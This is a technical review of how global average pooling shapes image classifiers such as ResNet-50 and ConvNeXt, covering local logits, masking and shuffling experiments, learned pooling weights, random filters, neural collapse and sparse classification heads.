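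The share of correct foreground locations is better evidence, because it counts only one prediction per location. Random guessing would get 0.1% right, and ResNet-50 got 33.7%. The local scores therefore almost certainly carry class information, but that information might not come from the part of the object at that location.

### Overlapping views and covered objects

The filter sizes and strides in ResNet-50 allow each location in the final feature map to receive input from a window more than 400 pixels wide. This is wider than the image, although the pixels near the centre of the window usually matter most. Neighbouring locations share nearly all of their possible input, so they are far from independent observations.

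To test where the information comes from, Karjauv covered everything outside the boxes. ResNet-50's share of foreground locations classified correctly barely changed, from 33.7% to 33.5%, and the other networks' shares changed by less than two percentage points. On balance, classifying the foreground locations correctly doesn't depend on the surroundings.

Covering the objects instead affected the five networks very differently. In Swin-B, the correct class ranked first in at least one background location in 89.2% of the original images, but in only 35.8% of those with the object covered. The background locations apparently got their information from the object, which fits how attention spreads information across the grid. Swin-B's high share of correct foreground locations is therefore weak evidence that it localises objects well, because the correct label also appears far outside them.

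ResNet-50's rate fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%. Some of what remained reflects real context in the background. In every picture of a web site, the correct class still ranked first somewhere in the background. In MaxViT-B, the same was true of 98% of basketball pictures, where Karjauv points to the players and the court.

For other classes, covering the object made the correct label more common in the background. With ResNet-50, the rate rose from 33.3% to 71.8% for jacamars (tropical birds) and from 33.3% to 66.7% for garden spiders. In one spider photograph that Karjauv examined, the locations on the web had the label "spider web", but some switched to "garden spider" after the spider was covered.

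At least in this photograph, the cover itself caused the switch, rather than the network's association of webs with spiders. When Karjauv removed the spider with an image generator, the web locations kept the label "spider web". Covering the same area of this spiderless picture made some of them switch again, whatever the colour of the cover. The 28.7% therefore mixes the effect of context with the effect of an unnatural image, and it can't replace a control for wrong classes.

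The 1,000 classes also include no label for an empty location, so a patch of sky has to get one of them, and the network never had to learn a sensible choice for it. Discarding locations with weak scores helps only a little. In ConvNeXt-B, one such rule reduced the share of images with correct labels in the background from 55.2% to 45.4%, but it also reduced the share of foreground locations labeled correctly from 58.3% to 54.1%.

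A location can be classified correctly even if the network doesn't use it to make its prediction. Karjauv applied a vision transformer's classification head to its final patch tokens, which don't affect that network's prediction, and the correct class ranked first for 72.7% of the foreground patches.

### Networks that normalise after pooling

ConvNeXt is one of the networks that normalise the pooled vector before the linear layer, so the local logits don't average exactly to the image's logits. By default, Wightman's *timm/models/convnext.py* (2022), part of the library from which Karjauv took the networks, pools, then normalises, then applies the linear layer. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.convnext* uses the same order.

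Suppose a feature map has two channels and two locations, with the values (4, 0) at the first location and (0, 2) at the second. The pooled vector is (2, 1), and subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation normalises it to (1, −1). Normalising each location separately gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose average is (0, 0). The first channel therefore has the larger value in the network's own calculation, which pools first, but the two channels are equal when each location is normalised before averaging.

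Leaving out the normalisation would not solve the problem, because the linear layer learned its weights on normalised inputs. Subtracting each location's own average over the channels is a linear step, so only the division stops the local logits from averaging to the image's logits. If every location is instead divided by the standard deviation of the pooled vector, the local logits average to the image's logits exactly. In the example, this standard deviation is 0.5, so the locations become (4, −4) and (−2, 2), which average to (1, −1).

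Karjauv derives the identity for a single linear layer and doesn't mention ConvNeXt's extra normalisation step, so it is unclear what the local scores for that network represent. MaxViT-B probably has the same problem, because the change log in PyPI's *(Unofficial) PyTorch Image Models* lists a shared head for both designs. ResNet-50 doesn't have this step, so its results are unaffected.

A similar problem arises in Karjauv's experiments on COCO, a set of everyday scenes with outlines of objects from 80 classes. Karjauv took ten networks with frozen weights, most of them trained without class labels, and scaled each network's image-level features to length 1. He then trained a linear head on these features, using one randomly chosen label per image. The scaling is not linear, so the image's logits are no longer an exact average of the local logits.

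With a ResNet-50 trained by a method called DINO, the correct class ranked first in at least one foreground location in 87.1% of images. With the object covered, it still ranked first in at least one location outside the object in 77.4%, so the high detection rate can't be credited to the object alone. COCO's scenes offer plenty of context, and a cover that follows an object's outline leaves its shape visible. Either could have provided information about the class.

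### Several objects and one label

Karjauv interprets classifiers with global average pooling as a form of *multiple-instance learning*, in which training labels apply to bags of examples rather than to individual examples. The image is the bag and its locations are the examples. In the classic version, a bag is positive if at least one of its examples is positive, which would suggest taking the maximum over locations, but global average pooling takes the mean.

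Algebraically, this description is exact for the logits. Treating the locations as separate examples is an approximation, as Karjauv acknowledges, because their inputs overlap. It is also an open question whether training on whole images teaches a network to label individual locations correctly. Karjauv tested this with artificial images.

Each image contained three to five geometric symbols from 20 classes, in random positions, sizes and colours on a plain background. The training label was the class of one randomly chosen symbol. Karjauv trained a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer from scratch on 500,000 of these images and applied the loss only after averaging.

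A network can't tell which symbol supplied the label, so the best it can do is choose one of the visible symbols, which is right in (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/3 = 26.1% of cases on average. Both networks were about 26% accurate, but ResNet-18's local label matched a symbol at that location for 94% of foreground locations.

The other symbols in each image are plausible wrong answers, which gives this experiment a control that the ImageNet results lack. If each location were labeled with a visible symbol regardless of position, only about 26% of the labels would be correct, or slightly more where symbols share a location. The 94% accuracy shows that training with averaging and single labels can produce local scores that depend on what is nearby. But the symbols were simple and the backgrounds empty, so the figure can't be expected to hold for photographs.

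The transformer reached 63%, and longer training reduced this to 35.5%. Karjauv warns against using the result to rank the two designs because the transformer's training settings received little tuning.

### What averaging does to a strong response

Suppose the local logit for "garden spider" is 10 at one of 49 locations and 0 at the other 48. The image's logit for that class is the average, 10/49, or about 0.20. If the local logit for "spider web" is 0.3 everywhere, its image logit is also 0.3, and the network predicts "spider web" even though the logit for "garden spider" is over 30 times as high as the logit for "spider web" where the spider is. For the network to predict "garden spider", the local logit there would have to exceed 14.7.

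Karjauv suspects that this dilution causes many of the errors on ImageNet-A. Averaging does dilute local responses, and this should affect small objects most. How many errors it explains is unknown, because a location can have the correct label without a strong response. In the example, even a local logit of 0.4 for "garden spider" would have ranked it first at that location.

Averaging also differs from a majority vote, because the number of locations where each class comes first doesn't determine the prediction. If the local logit for "garden spider" is 20 at the spider's location, its image logit becomes 0.41 and the prediction changes, although "spider web" still comes first at 48 of the 49 locations.

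The average can even be right when every location is wrong. Suppose there are three locations, and the correct class has a local logit of 2 at each. Three wrong classes each have a local logit of 3 at a different location and 0 at the other two. A wrong class has the highest logit at every location, but the correct class has the highest average, 2 compared with 1 for each of the others. Averaging can therefore favor a class with weaker evidence at every location over classes with stronger evidence at only one. This may partly explain why ResNet-50 classifies 80.3% of images correctly with only a third of its foreground locations correct.

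### Weighted averages

A network could instead give some locations more weight than others. Let a(x, y) be the weights for one channel and G(u, v) their Fourier coefficients. The weighted sum is then

Σₓ Σᵧ a(x, y) A(x, y) = (1/HW) Σ_u Σ_v G(u, v)* F(u, v),

where the star denotes the complex conjugate. With equal weights of 1/(HW), G(0, 0) is 1 and all the other coefficients are zero, which leaves the ordinary mean. Any unequal weights have at least one other non-zero coefficient, so the sum can respond to the spatial remainder.

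The two 2 by 2 channels from the earlier example both have a mean of 1, but the first has a 4 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere, while the second has a 1 everywhere. If the top left corner has a weight of 0.4 and each other location has a weight of 0.2, the weighted sum is 1.6 for the first channel and 1 for the second. The Fourier coefficients give the same result for the first channel. The weights have coefficients 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the channel's four coefficients are all 4, so the sum is (4 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 1.6.

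*FlexPooling with Simple Auxiliary Classifiers in Deep Networks* (Ali, Alsuwaidi and Khan, 2026) lets a network learn such weights for each channel. Its FlexPool layer starts with equal weights and trains them with the rest of the network. This would add 100,352 weights to ResNet-50, far fewer than the 100 million of a fully connected layer, because all classes share the same spatial weights for a given channel.

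The weights can become negative during training, so Ali and colleagues also tried a penalty that pushes each channel's weights towards a sum of 1. In Fourier terms, the penalty keeps G(0, 0) near 1 but doesn't constrain the other frequencies. It doesn't guarantee a true average, since weights of 2 and −1 also sum to 1.

They compared FlexPool with global average pooling in ResNet-20, a small network for 32 by 32 pixel images. Learning the weights without the penalty raised accuracy from 91.63% to 91.91% on CIFAR-10, from 66.18% to 66.50% on the 100-class CIFAR-100, and from 46.50% to 47.03% on a reduced version of ImageNet. The largest gain was on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, from 91.38% to 92.35%.

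Adding the penalty and dropout brought the total gains to between 0.7 and 2.6 percentage points, but the network with average pooling did not use dropout, so one can't tell how much of the gains came from the pooling. Ali and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point are hard to interpret. One would also expect small gains if the earlier layers can already turn useful patterns into channel means.

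A second set of experiments added auxiliary classifiers, which pool the feature maps at earlier stages and contribute to the training loss. On Fashion-MNIST, average pooling now reached 93.55%, and FlexPool without the penalty was only 0.1 points better. On CIFAR-10, FlexPool was 2.3 points better than average pooling, but mainly because average pooling had become worse. FlexPool reached 91.61%, about the same as the 91.63% average pooling had reached without the auxiliary classifiers.

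## Shuffling locations and shuffling channels

Shuffling the values within a channel immediately before pooling does not change the channel's mean, so the logits stay the same. To test whether a classifier depends on the spatial arrangement of its feature maps, researchers have to shuffle locations at an earlier layer, before at least one of the convolutions.

### Two ways to shuffle locations

A *column shuffle* moves all the values at a location together. An *independent shuffle* uses a separate random order for each channel, so it also breaks up combinations of channels that were active in the same place.

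Suppose channels A and B are both (1, 0) over two locations, and the next layer computes ReLU(A + B − 1), which is positive only where both channels are active. The output is (1, 0), with a mean of 0.5. A column shuffle turns both channels into (0, 1), and the mean is still 0.5. If an independent shuffle changes only B to (0, 1), the output is (0, 0) and the mean falls to 0.

A column shuffle can't affect the final means if only 1 by 1 convolutions, batch normalisation and ReLUs follow, because these apply the same function to each location separately. A 3 by 3 convolution combines neighbouring locations, so either kind of shuffle can change the means if one follows. Every block of ResNet-50, including the last, contains a 3 by 3 convolution.

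The interpretation also depends on whether the network was trained with shuffling. If researchers shuffle the maps of an already trained network, a drop in accuracy suggests that the network was using the arrangement, although it was not trained on shuffled maps and could make errors for that reason alone. If they train a network with shuffling, they learn whether a network can do without the arrangement, but a network trained normally may still use it.

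### New classifiers on shuffled features

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, studied a version of AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones and no global average pooling. They trained it on ImageNet, then trained linear classifiers on each layer's features to recognise 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of everyday photographs with about 5,000 training images.

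They altered the features in three ways. The first was a column shuffle, with a new random order for every image. The second was max pooling, which reduces each channel to its largest value. The third was binarising, which sets every positive value to 1 and so leaves only information about which channels are active at each location. The table gives the mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well the classifiers rank images that contain an object above those that don't.

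| Layer | Intact | Shuffled | Max-pooled | Binarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv-1 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 25.4 | 17.7 |
| conv-2 | 45.3 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 43.0 |
| conv-3 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 54.1 | 47.2 |
| conv-4 | 54.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
| conv-5 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 60.8 |

At conv-3, shuffling loses 9.7 points, but max pooling, which removes the locations altogether, gains 3.4. The loss from shuffling therefore can't simply measure how much the arrangement matters.

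A likely reason is that the linear classifier has a separate weight w_kl for every channel k at every location l. Averaged over all possible orders, its score for an image is

Σ_k w̄_k Σ_l A_k(l),

where w̄_k is the average of channel k's weights over the locations. Linear classifiers usually train on a convex loss, and for a convex loss the average over many scores is never lower than the loss at the average score. Giving each channel the same weight everywhere is therefore at least as good as any other choice, and the classifier then depends only on the channel means.

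The shuffled scores thus roughly estimate how well the channel means would do, but they are probably too low. At conv-5, which has 256 channels on a 6 by 6 grid, the classifier has to fit 9,216 weights per class when 256 weights would be enough, and it has only 5,000 images to learn from.

Even so, shuffling lowers the score by only 9% at conv-5, compared with 40% at conv-1. On ImageNet, max pooling the conv-5 features lowered accuracy from 43.2% to 41.5%. By AlexNet's last convolutional layer, most of the class information that a linear classifier can decode is apparently in how strongly the channels respond rather than where they respond. The maps still contain location information, since max pooling lowered the score from 47.6 to 25.4 on object detection, which also requires finding each object.

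Binarising also reduces accuracy only slightly in the later layers, and by only 0.4 points in the last fully connected layer before the output. Much of the class information is therefore in which units are active. The same question comes up for ResNet-50 in the experiments that swap zero-frequency terms.

All these results come from newly trained classifiers, so they show what can be decoded from the feature maps, which may differ from what the original network uses. AlexNet's own fully connected layers have a separate weight for each location, so they could have used the spatial arrangement of the features.

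### Training with shuffled layers

In *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information* (2020), Fan, Xian and colleagues shuffled the locations in every channel independently before each chosen convolution inside the network, using new random orders at every pass. In a separate condition, they kept the locations in place and shuffled the order of the channels.

They did this in the last 30% of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers and tested it on CIFAR-100.

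| Shuffled in training | Shuffled in testing | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 74.10 |
| Nothing | Locations | 23.49 |
| Locations | Locations | 74.07 |
| Locations | Nothing | 73.74 |
| Nothing | Channels | 1.04 |
| Channels | Channels | 67.56 |
| Channels | Nothing | 67.80 |

A network trained with shuffled locations loses almost no accuracy, but an ordinary network loses two thirds of its accuracy when locations are shuffled only after training. The ordinary network's late layers evidently depend on something the shuffle destroys, which could be the spatial arrangement of each channel or the combinations of channels at each location. Fan and colleagues didn't try a column shuffle, which would have preserved those combinations.

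The retrained network's result is less surprising given that the last three convolutional layers of a standard VGG-16 have grids of only 2 by 2 locations for images of this size, so the shuffle has little spatial arrangement to remove. Accuracy was still 71.44% with shuffling in the last 54% of the layers, where some grids are larger, but it fell to 57.05% with shuffling in the last 77%.

On ImageNet, the grids are larger, but Fan and colleagues shuffled far fewer layers. Training and testing VGG-16 with shuffled locations in its last convolutional layer raised its accuracy from 72.96% to 73.51%. Shuffling the last of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, including its skip connection, reduced accuracy from 75.47% to 74.68%. Shuffling the last block of the deeper ResNet-152 reduced accuracy from 77.66% to 76.64%. Fan and colleagues report one figure per network, from the best-performing models, so the small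 gain for VGG-16 may well be noise.

Shuffling a channel preserves all its values, not only their mean. For example, the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 have the same mean as four ones, but after subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU, the means are 0.75 and 0, whatever the order of the values. A convolution after the shuffle can therefore still respond to whether activation is concentrated or spread out. Such information can be useful on its own. A VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 images with all their pixels shuffled was 16.02% accurate, compared with 1% for guessing, presumably because it could still use the colours.

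Another of Fan and colleagues' designs also removes this information. It averages every channel before the last few layers and replaces the remaining convolutions with fully connected layers, which receive only the means. On ImageNet, replacing the last convolutional layer or block this way gave 72.55% accuracy for VGG-16 and 74.57% for ResNet-50, and replacing the last 10% of the blocks in ResNet-152 gave 76.93%. These networks can therefore learn to do the last part of their computation on channel means alone while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy.

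Fan and colleagues also trained an object detector with shuffled locations in the last layer of its ResNet-50. Its detection score fell from 50% to 34%, and the share of predictions with the right class but a badly placed box doubled from 14.2% to 28.4%. Including those predictions, the detector got the class right 73.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% without shuffling. As in AlexNet, shuffling harmed localization much more than classification.

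### Classifying from small patches

Some networks can't use the arrangement of distant image parts. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, replaced most of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 convolutions with 1 by 1 convolutions, so each location in the final feature map receives input from only a small square of the image. The resulting BagNets score each square with a linear classifier and average the scores.

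ResNet-50's logits are also averages of local scores, but each of its locations can receive input from the whole image. In a BagNet with 33-pixel squares, a score for "bicycle" can depend on a wheel or part of the frame, but not on whether the wheels are attached to the frame. This BagNet's five highest-scoring classes included the right one for 87.6% of ImageNet images, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16. With 17-pixel squares, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's.

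BagNets classify ImageNet quite well without using the large-scale spatial arrangement of an image. Brendel and Bethge also argue that ordinary networks work in a similar way, and they tested this without retraining those networks.

In one test, VGG-16's top-five accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when an algorithm scrambled images into textures with similar local features. But the algorithm matches statistics of a VGG network's own features, so the test favours VGG-16. The method doesn't work for ResNets.

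Another test covered patches totaling a quarter of the image, either one at a time or all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects on a logit add up to the joint effect if the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16, this was nearly true for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks had stronger interactions between patches.

They also covered the 100 small squares, about 13% of the image, that a BagNet with 33-pixel patches scored highest. ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.29. When they instead chose the squares with four common methods that analyse ResNet-50 itself, the probability fell only to between 0.38 and 0.55. The same small regions therefore matter to both networks, but ResNet-50 may still combine them in ways that a BagNet can't.

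*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent networks, without retraining them, on images cut into a grid of pieces and shuffled. The images came from 16 broad categories, and most were photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each network kept, with human participants for comparison.

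| | 3 by 3 pieces | 6 by 6 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 |
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 |

With a 3 by 3 grid of pieces, each about 75 pixels wide, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy even though the shuffle destroyed the object's overall shape. This supports Brendel and Bethge's view that large-scale arrangement matters little. With a 6 by 6 grid, the network lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues take this as a sign that it relies on local shapes, such as the outline of a part.

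Cutting up the images also damages local features, so the loss doesn't show that ResNet-50 needs larger regions than a BagNet. Each piece in the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, and only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel squares that a BagNet would use fit inside one piece. The rest include parts of unrelated pieces. Testing a BagNet on the same images would be useful, since a similar loss would mean that damage to local features is enough to explain ResNet-50's result.

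The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the difference between 27.6% and 61.8% must come from training. Burgert and colleagues mention that some of the methods used to vary the training images, such as covering parts of them, may resemble the test. The architecture of an ordinary ResNet-50 doesn't determine how much the network depends on arrangement.

### Random spatial filters

Another way to study spatial arrangement is to have the network process it with untrained filters. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, split each convolution of a ResNet into two steps. The first applies several spatial filters to each channel separately, and the second combines the results with a 1 by 1 convolution. They left the spatial filters at their random starting values and trained only the second step.

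On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, these networks were only slightly less accurate than networks that learned both steps, and widening the networks closed the gap. Networks with trained spatial filters and random 1 by 1 convolutions were far less accurate.

For the ResNets, the small gap follows largely from algebra. Let f₁, …, f₉ be random 3 by 3 filters, let A be a channel, and write ∗ for convolution. A weighted sum of the filtered channels is

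Σ_j a_j (f_j ∗ A) = (Σ_j a_j f_j) ∗ A.

The 1 by 1 convolution thus builds a new filter from the random ones. A 3 by 3 filter has nine weights, and Cazenavette and colleagues gave each input channel nine random filters. Nine random filters are almost always linearly independent, so a weighted sum of them can equal any 3 by 3 filter. If no nonlinearity comes between the two steps, training can therefore produce any such filter without changing the random ones.

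*The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) states this equivalence and reports results consistent with it. With frozen random filters, ResNet-50 and three other networks that follow spatial convolutions with 1 by 1 convolutions lost 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, while networks without this structure lost at least 16.

Equivalence doesn't explain everything. Cazenavette and colleagues' networks became much less accurate when every channel used the same nine random filters, even though these would normally allow the same weighted sums. Perhaps the right sums are harder to learn when channels share filters.

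Their experiments with ConvMixer are a stricter test, because the algebra doesn't apply to a network with a single 8 by 8 spatial filter per channel and a nonlinearity before the 1 by 1 convolution. Random filters still reduce accuracy only slightly, even on ImageNet. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) reports a similar result for a small version of ConvNeXt V2. With its spatial filters frozen as copies of only eight types, the network reached 82.5% on ImageNet, a quarter of a percentage point below the original design.

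These networks still need information about how values are arranged. When Cazenavette and colleagues replaced the random filters in the ResNet with ones that return each channel unchanged, accuracy collapsed. 1 by 1 convolutions and ReLUs alone can't respond to how neighbouring values are arranged, but a random filter can, as the earlier example of a classifier with one untrained filter showed. The network learns which of the filters' responses to combine, so the arrangement still affects the channel means.

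### Shuffling channels after training

The head applies a separate weight to each channel, so its output depends on the order of the channels but not on the order of the locations. In the earlier example of a head with two channels, "cat" has a positive weight on the first channel and a negative one on the second, and "dog" has the reverse. If the channel means are 1 and 3, the logits are 0.2 for "cat" and 1.4 for "dog". Swapping the means but not the weights gives 4.2 for "cat" and −2.2 for "dog", which changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat".

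Reordering the head's weights to match would restore the original logits. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes this as a permutation symmetry, in which reordering a layer's units and making the matching change in the next layer leaves the function unchanged. A channel's position has no meaning in itself, but a trained head depends on each channel's mean being multiplied by the weights learned for that channel.

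Fan and colleagues' results for VGG-16 agree with this. Shuffling the channels after training reduced accuracy to 1.04%, which is no better than guessing, while shuffling the locations reduced it to 23.49%. Even with retraining, shuffling the channels lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. *ShuffleBlock* (2021) also reports that randomly shuffling channels during training drastically reduces performance.

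### Position and class under a channel shuffle

Islam and colleagues nevertheless claim that information about the object, unlike information about its position, largely doesn't depend on channel order. Their evidence comes from the task in which a CIFAR-10 picture appears in one cell of a black grid. They compared the original network with PermuteNet, a ResNet-18 that randomly shuffles the pooled vector before the linear head. They trained each network either to identify the cell or to recognise the object in the picture. The table gives the networks' accuracy in percent, with zero padding.

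| Grid | Cell, original | Cell, PermuteNet | Object, original | Object, PermuteNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 100 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 73.6 |
| 5 by 5 | 100 | 37.8 | 82.4 | 72.2 |
| 7 by 7 | 100 | 21.4 | 82.1 | 69.9 |

The whole PermuteNet network, including the convolutional layers and the head, was trained with the shuffle in place. The result therefore shows what a network can learn to do without channel order. The head of an ordinary classifier, trained without the shuffle, would still fail if its input channels were shuffled.

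Islam and colleagues don't specify whether the order changed at every pass. It probably did, because the head could simply have learned a fixed order and accuracy would not have suffered. With a new order each time, the argument about Agrawal and colleagues' shuffled locations applies to the channels. The best linear head gives every channel the same weight, so the logit of class c becomes

z_c = b_c + w_c T,

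where T is the sum of all the channel means. PermuteNet has to convey its answer through this one number.

That is possible for a few classes. With the logits 0, T − 1 and 2T − 3, the first class wins when T is below 1, the second when T is between 1 and 2, and the third when T is above 2. The convolutional layers can learn to produce a different total for each class. As the number of classes grows, the totals must be closer together and are harder to distinguish.

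This could explain the table even if position and object information do not differ. There are always 10 kinds of object, but the number of cells rises from 9 to 25 to 49. On the 3 by 3 grid, where there are almost as many cells as kinds of object, PermuteNet identified the cell more often than the object. Its accuracy fell further below the original network's for cells than for objects, but the original network was more accurate on cells to begin with. Islam and colleagues also trained the networks for 100 epochs on objects and only 20 on cells.

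A fairer comparison would use 49 kinds of object on the 7 by 7 grid and train for equally long on both tasks. If the account above is right, PermuteNet's accuracy for objects should then fall sharply too.

### Position in ordinary networks

Islam and colleagues also tested a standard ImageNet-trained ResNet-18. They froze it and trained only a 1 by 1 convolution, followed by global average pooling, to identify the cell. Because averaging and linear scoring can be done in either order, this is a linear probe on the pooled vector. The probe recovered the position, but a version with shuffled channels did not. An ordinary classifier thus keeps decodable position information after pooling, at least for small pictures on a black background.

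Moving the image tests whether this information affects predictions. When Islam and colleagues shifted CIFAR-100 images by up to 8 pixels in each direction, an ordinary ResNet-18 predicted the same class in only 70.1% of cases. They trained another network with an added penalty on differences between the pooled vectors of two shifted versions of an image. Consistency rose to 85.6%, while accuracy remained at 72.6%. Some of the information that changes with position therefore affects the predicted class without making the network more accurate. But a shift of 8 pixels is a quarter of the image's width and can push part of an object out of view, so position alone does not explain every change in prediction.

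Islam and colleagues looked for the channels that carry position by flipping images horizontally and measuring how much each channel's mean changed on average. They used a ResNet-50 trained to label every pixel in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. Setting the 100 channels that changed most, out of 2,048, to zero lowered the segmentation score from 74.0% to 71.9%, while zeroing 100 random channels lowered it to 73.4%. With 500 channels zeroed, the score was 64.7% for those that changed most and 70.5% for random ones.

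Flipping an image also changes which way objects face, so a channel that responds to cars facing left will change its mean wherever the car is. Islam and colleagues tried to rule this out by also flipping the network's filters, but a network with flipped filters produces mirror images of the maps that the original network produces for the flipped image. Mirroring a map doesn't change its mean, so apart from small effects of subsampling, this check repeats the original measurement. The highest-ranked channels may also have generally larger values, in which case removing them would do more damage than removing random channels even if they carried no position information.

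Islam and colleagues found more specific evidence in images with pedestrians on only one side. They ranked channels by whether their means were higher when the pedestrians were on the left or on the right. Removing the top 10 "left" channels lowered the segmentation score for the left half of the images by 0.6 points, compared with 0.08 for the top 10 "right" channels. In a further test, removing "right" channels did more harm on the right side, which larger activations in general would not explain. At least some channels therefore seem to carry position information that the segmentation network uses, but the experiment doesn't test whether an image classifier uses such channels to choose a class.

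## What a class looks like across the final channels

ResNet-50's head receives 2,048 channel means per image, so each image is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, and the images of one class form a cloud. The centre of the cloud is the *class mean*, the average of the pooled vectors of the class's images. The *within-class spread* is the typical distance of the images from that centre.

Suppose a channel averages 2 for cats and 1 for dogs. If its standard deviation within each class is 0.2, the two groups hardly overlap, and this channel alone is almost enough to tell them apart. If the standard deviation is 2, the groups overlap heavily and the channel alone is nearly useless. But if 100 such channels vary independently within each class, their sum averages 100 more for cats than for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 2 × √100 = 20. The difference is then five times the standard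 deviation, the same ratio as for the single channel with a standard deviation of 0.2.

A class can be easy to recognise even if no channel has much *class selectivity*, meaning that no channel responds much more strongly to that class than to others. The information could be concentrated in a few selective channels or spread over hundreds of weakly selective ones.

### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) describe *neural collapse*, a simple geometry they found in networks that they kept training after almost all training errors had disappeared. The within-class spread shrinks towards zero relative to the distances between classes, so the pooled vectors of each class concentrate at its mean. The class means also become equally far apart. The head's weights for each class line up with that class's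 mean, measured from the average of all the class means, and the head ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

With three classes and three channels, the class means could be (1, 0, 0) for cats, (0, 1, 0) for dogs and (0, 0, 1) for zebras. Their average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting it from the cat mean gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and the other two classes give the same numbers in a different order. The cosine between any two of these centred means is −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees, so the class means form an equilateral triangle. For C classes, the cosine is −1/(C − 1). With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it is −1/999, so the centred means are almost perpendicular.

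If the head uses the centred class means as its weights, a cat image whose features equal the cat class mean gets a logit of 2/3 for "cat" and −1/3 for each other class.

Suppose instead that the class means are (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). They are still √2 apart, and their centred versions still meet at 120 degrees. The head's weights for "cat" become (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3), and a cat image gets exactly the same three logits. But each class now activates two of the three channels, and inactivity in the first channel counts as evidence for "cat". Neural collapse constrains distances and angles, which do not depend on how the class means align with the channels, so it doesn't determine whether a class uses few channels or many.

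### Collapse on ImageNet and on new images

The evidence for collapse comes from training images, late in training. Papyan and colleagues saw the trend on seven datasets, including ImageNet. A fully collapsed network would classify all its training images correctly, but ordinary ImageNet training usually stops while the network still misclassifies many of them. Collapse is therefore better understood as the limit that such a network approaches than as its final state.

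Validation images do not collapse completely onto the mean vectors of their classes' training images. If they did, a head that classifies those means correctly would make no errors. The ResNet-50 that Karjauv tested in 2026 classified 80.3% of validation images correctly, so the other 19.7% lie far enough from their class means to get the wrong label. Correctly classified images can also lie some distance from their class means, so the error rate understates the departure from complete collapse.

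Networks also don't collapse classes they were never trained on. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) trained only a new head for CIFAR-100's classes on a frozen ConvNeXt-Base, so one would not expect the pooled vectors to collapse. Their estimated effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, was about 123, whereas complete collapse of 100 classes would leave at most 99.

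### Heads with few weights per class

An ordinary head has a weight on every channel for every class. Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested how many of these weights are necessary. They kept the convolutional layers of trained networks fixed and trained new heads to minimise

classification loss + λ [α Σ |w_ck| + ½(1 − α) Σ w_ck²].

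The sum of absolute values pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is. In the simplest case, this is the soft thresholding from the scattering experiments. With a threshold of 0.2, the weights 0.9, 0.1 and −0.05 become 0.7, 0 and 0. Increasing λ removes more weights, which gives a series of heads with fewer and fewer channels per class.

In an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, using about 20 to 30 of the 2,048 final channels for each class was enough to stay within roughly five percentage points of the original accuracy. Different classes can use different channels, so the whole head may need many more than 30.

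A sparse head shows that the class can be decoded from a few channels, but not that the original head relies on only those channels. If two channels always have the same mean, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same logits as weights of 1 and 0, so the original head may use both channels while the sparse head keeps only one. The result is good evidence that the channels are redundant, but poor evidence about how an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches its decision.

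### Counting active channels

One can also ignore the head and count the channels that respond to a class. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, counted a channel as active for an image if its mean exceeded 0.001, then averaged the count over each class's correctly classified images. In DenseNet-201, most classes activated fewer than 20 channels of the last convolution. In ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt-Large, the corresponding layers had several hundred active channels per class. They conclude that DenseNet encodes each class in a compact, selective set of features.

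The comparison doesn't account for the number of channels in each layer. Each layer in a DenseNet adds a small group of channels to those of the layers before it. The last convolution of DenseNet-201 outputs only 32 channels, so 19 active channels are 59% of its output. ResNet-50's last stage outputs 2,048 channels, so even 800 active channels would be only 39%.

The count is also hard to interpret because DenseNet applies normalisation and the ReLU before each convolution, so the convolution's output can be negative. A channel with a strongly negative mean counts as inactive. If positive and negative means were equally common, 16 of the 32 channels would be active, which is not far from what Williamson and colleagues observed. The normalisation that follows can shift or reverse these values, so an "inactive" channel may well contribute to the pooled vector.

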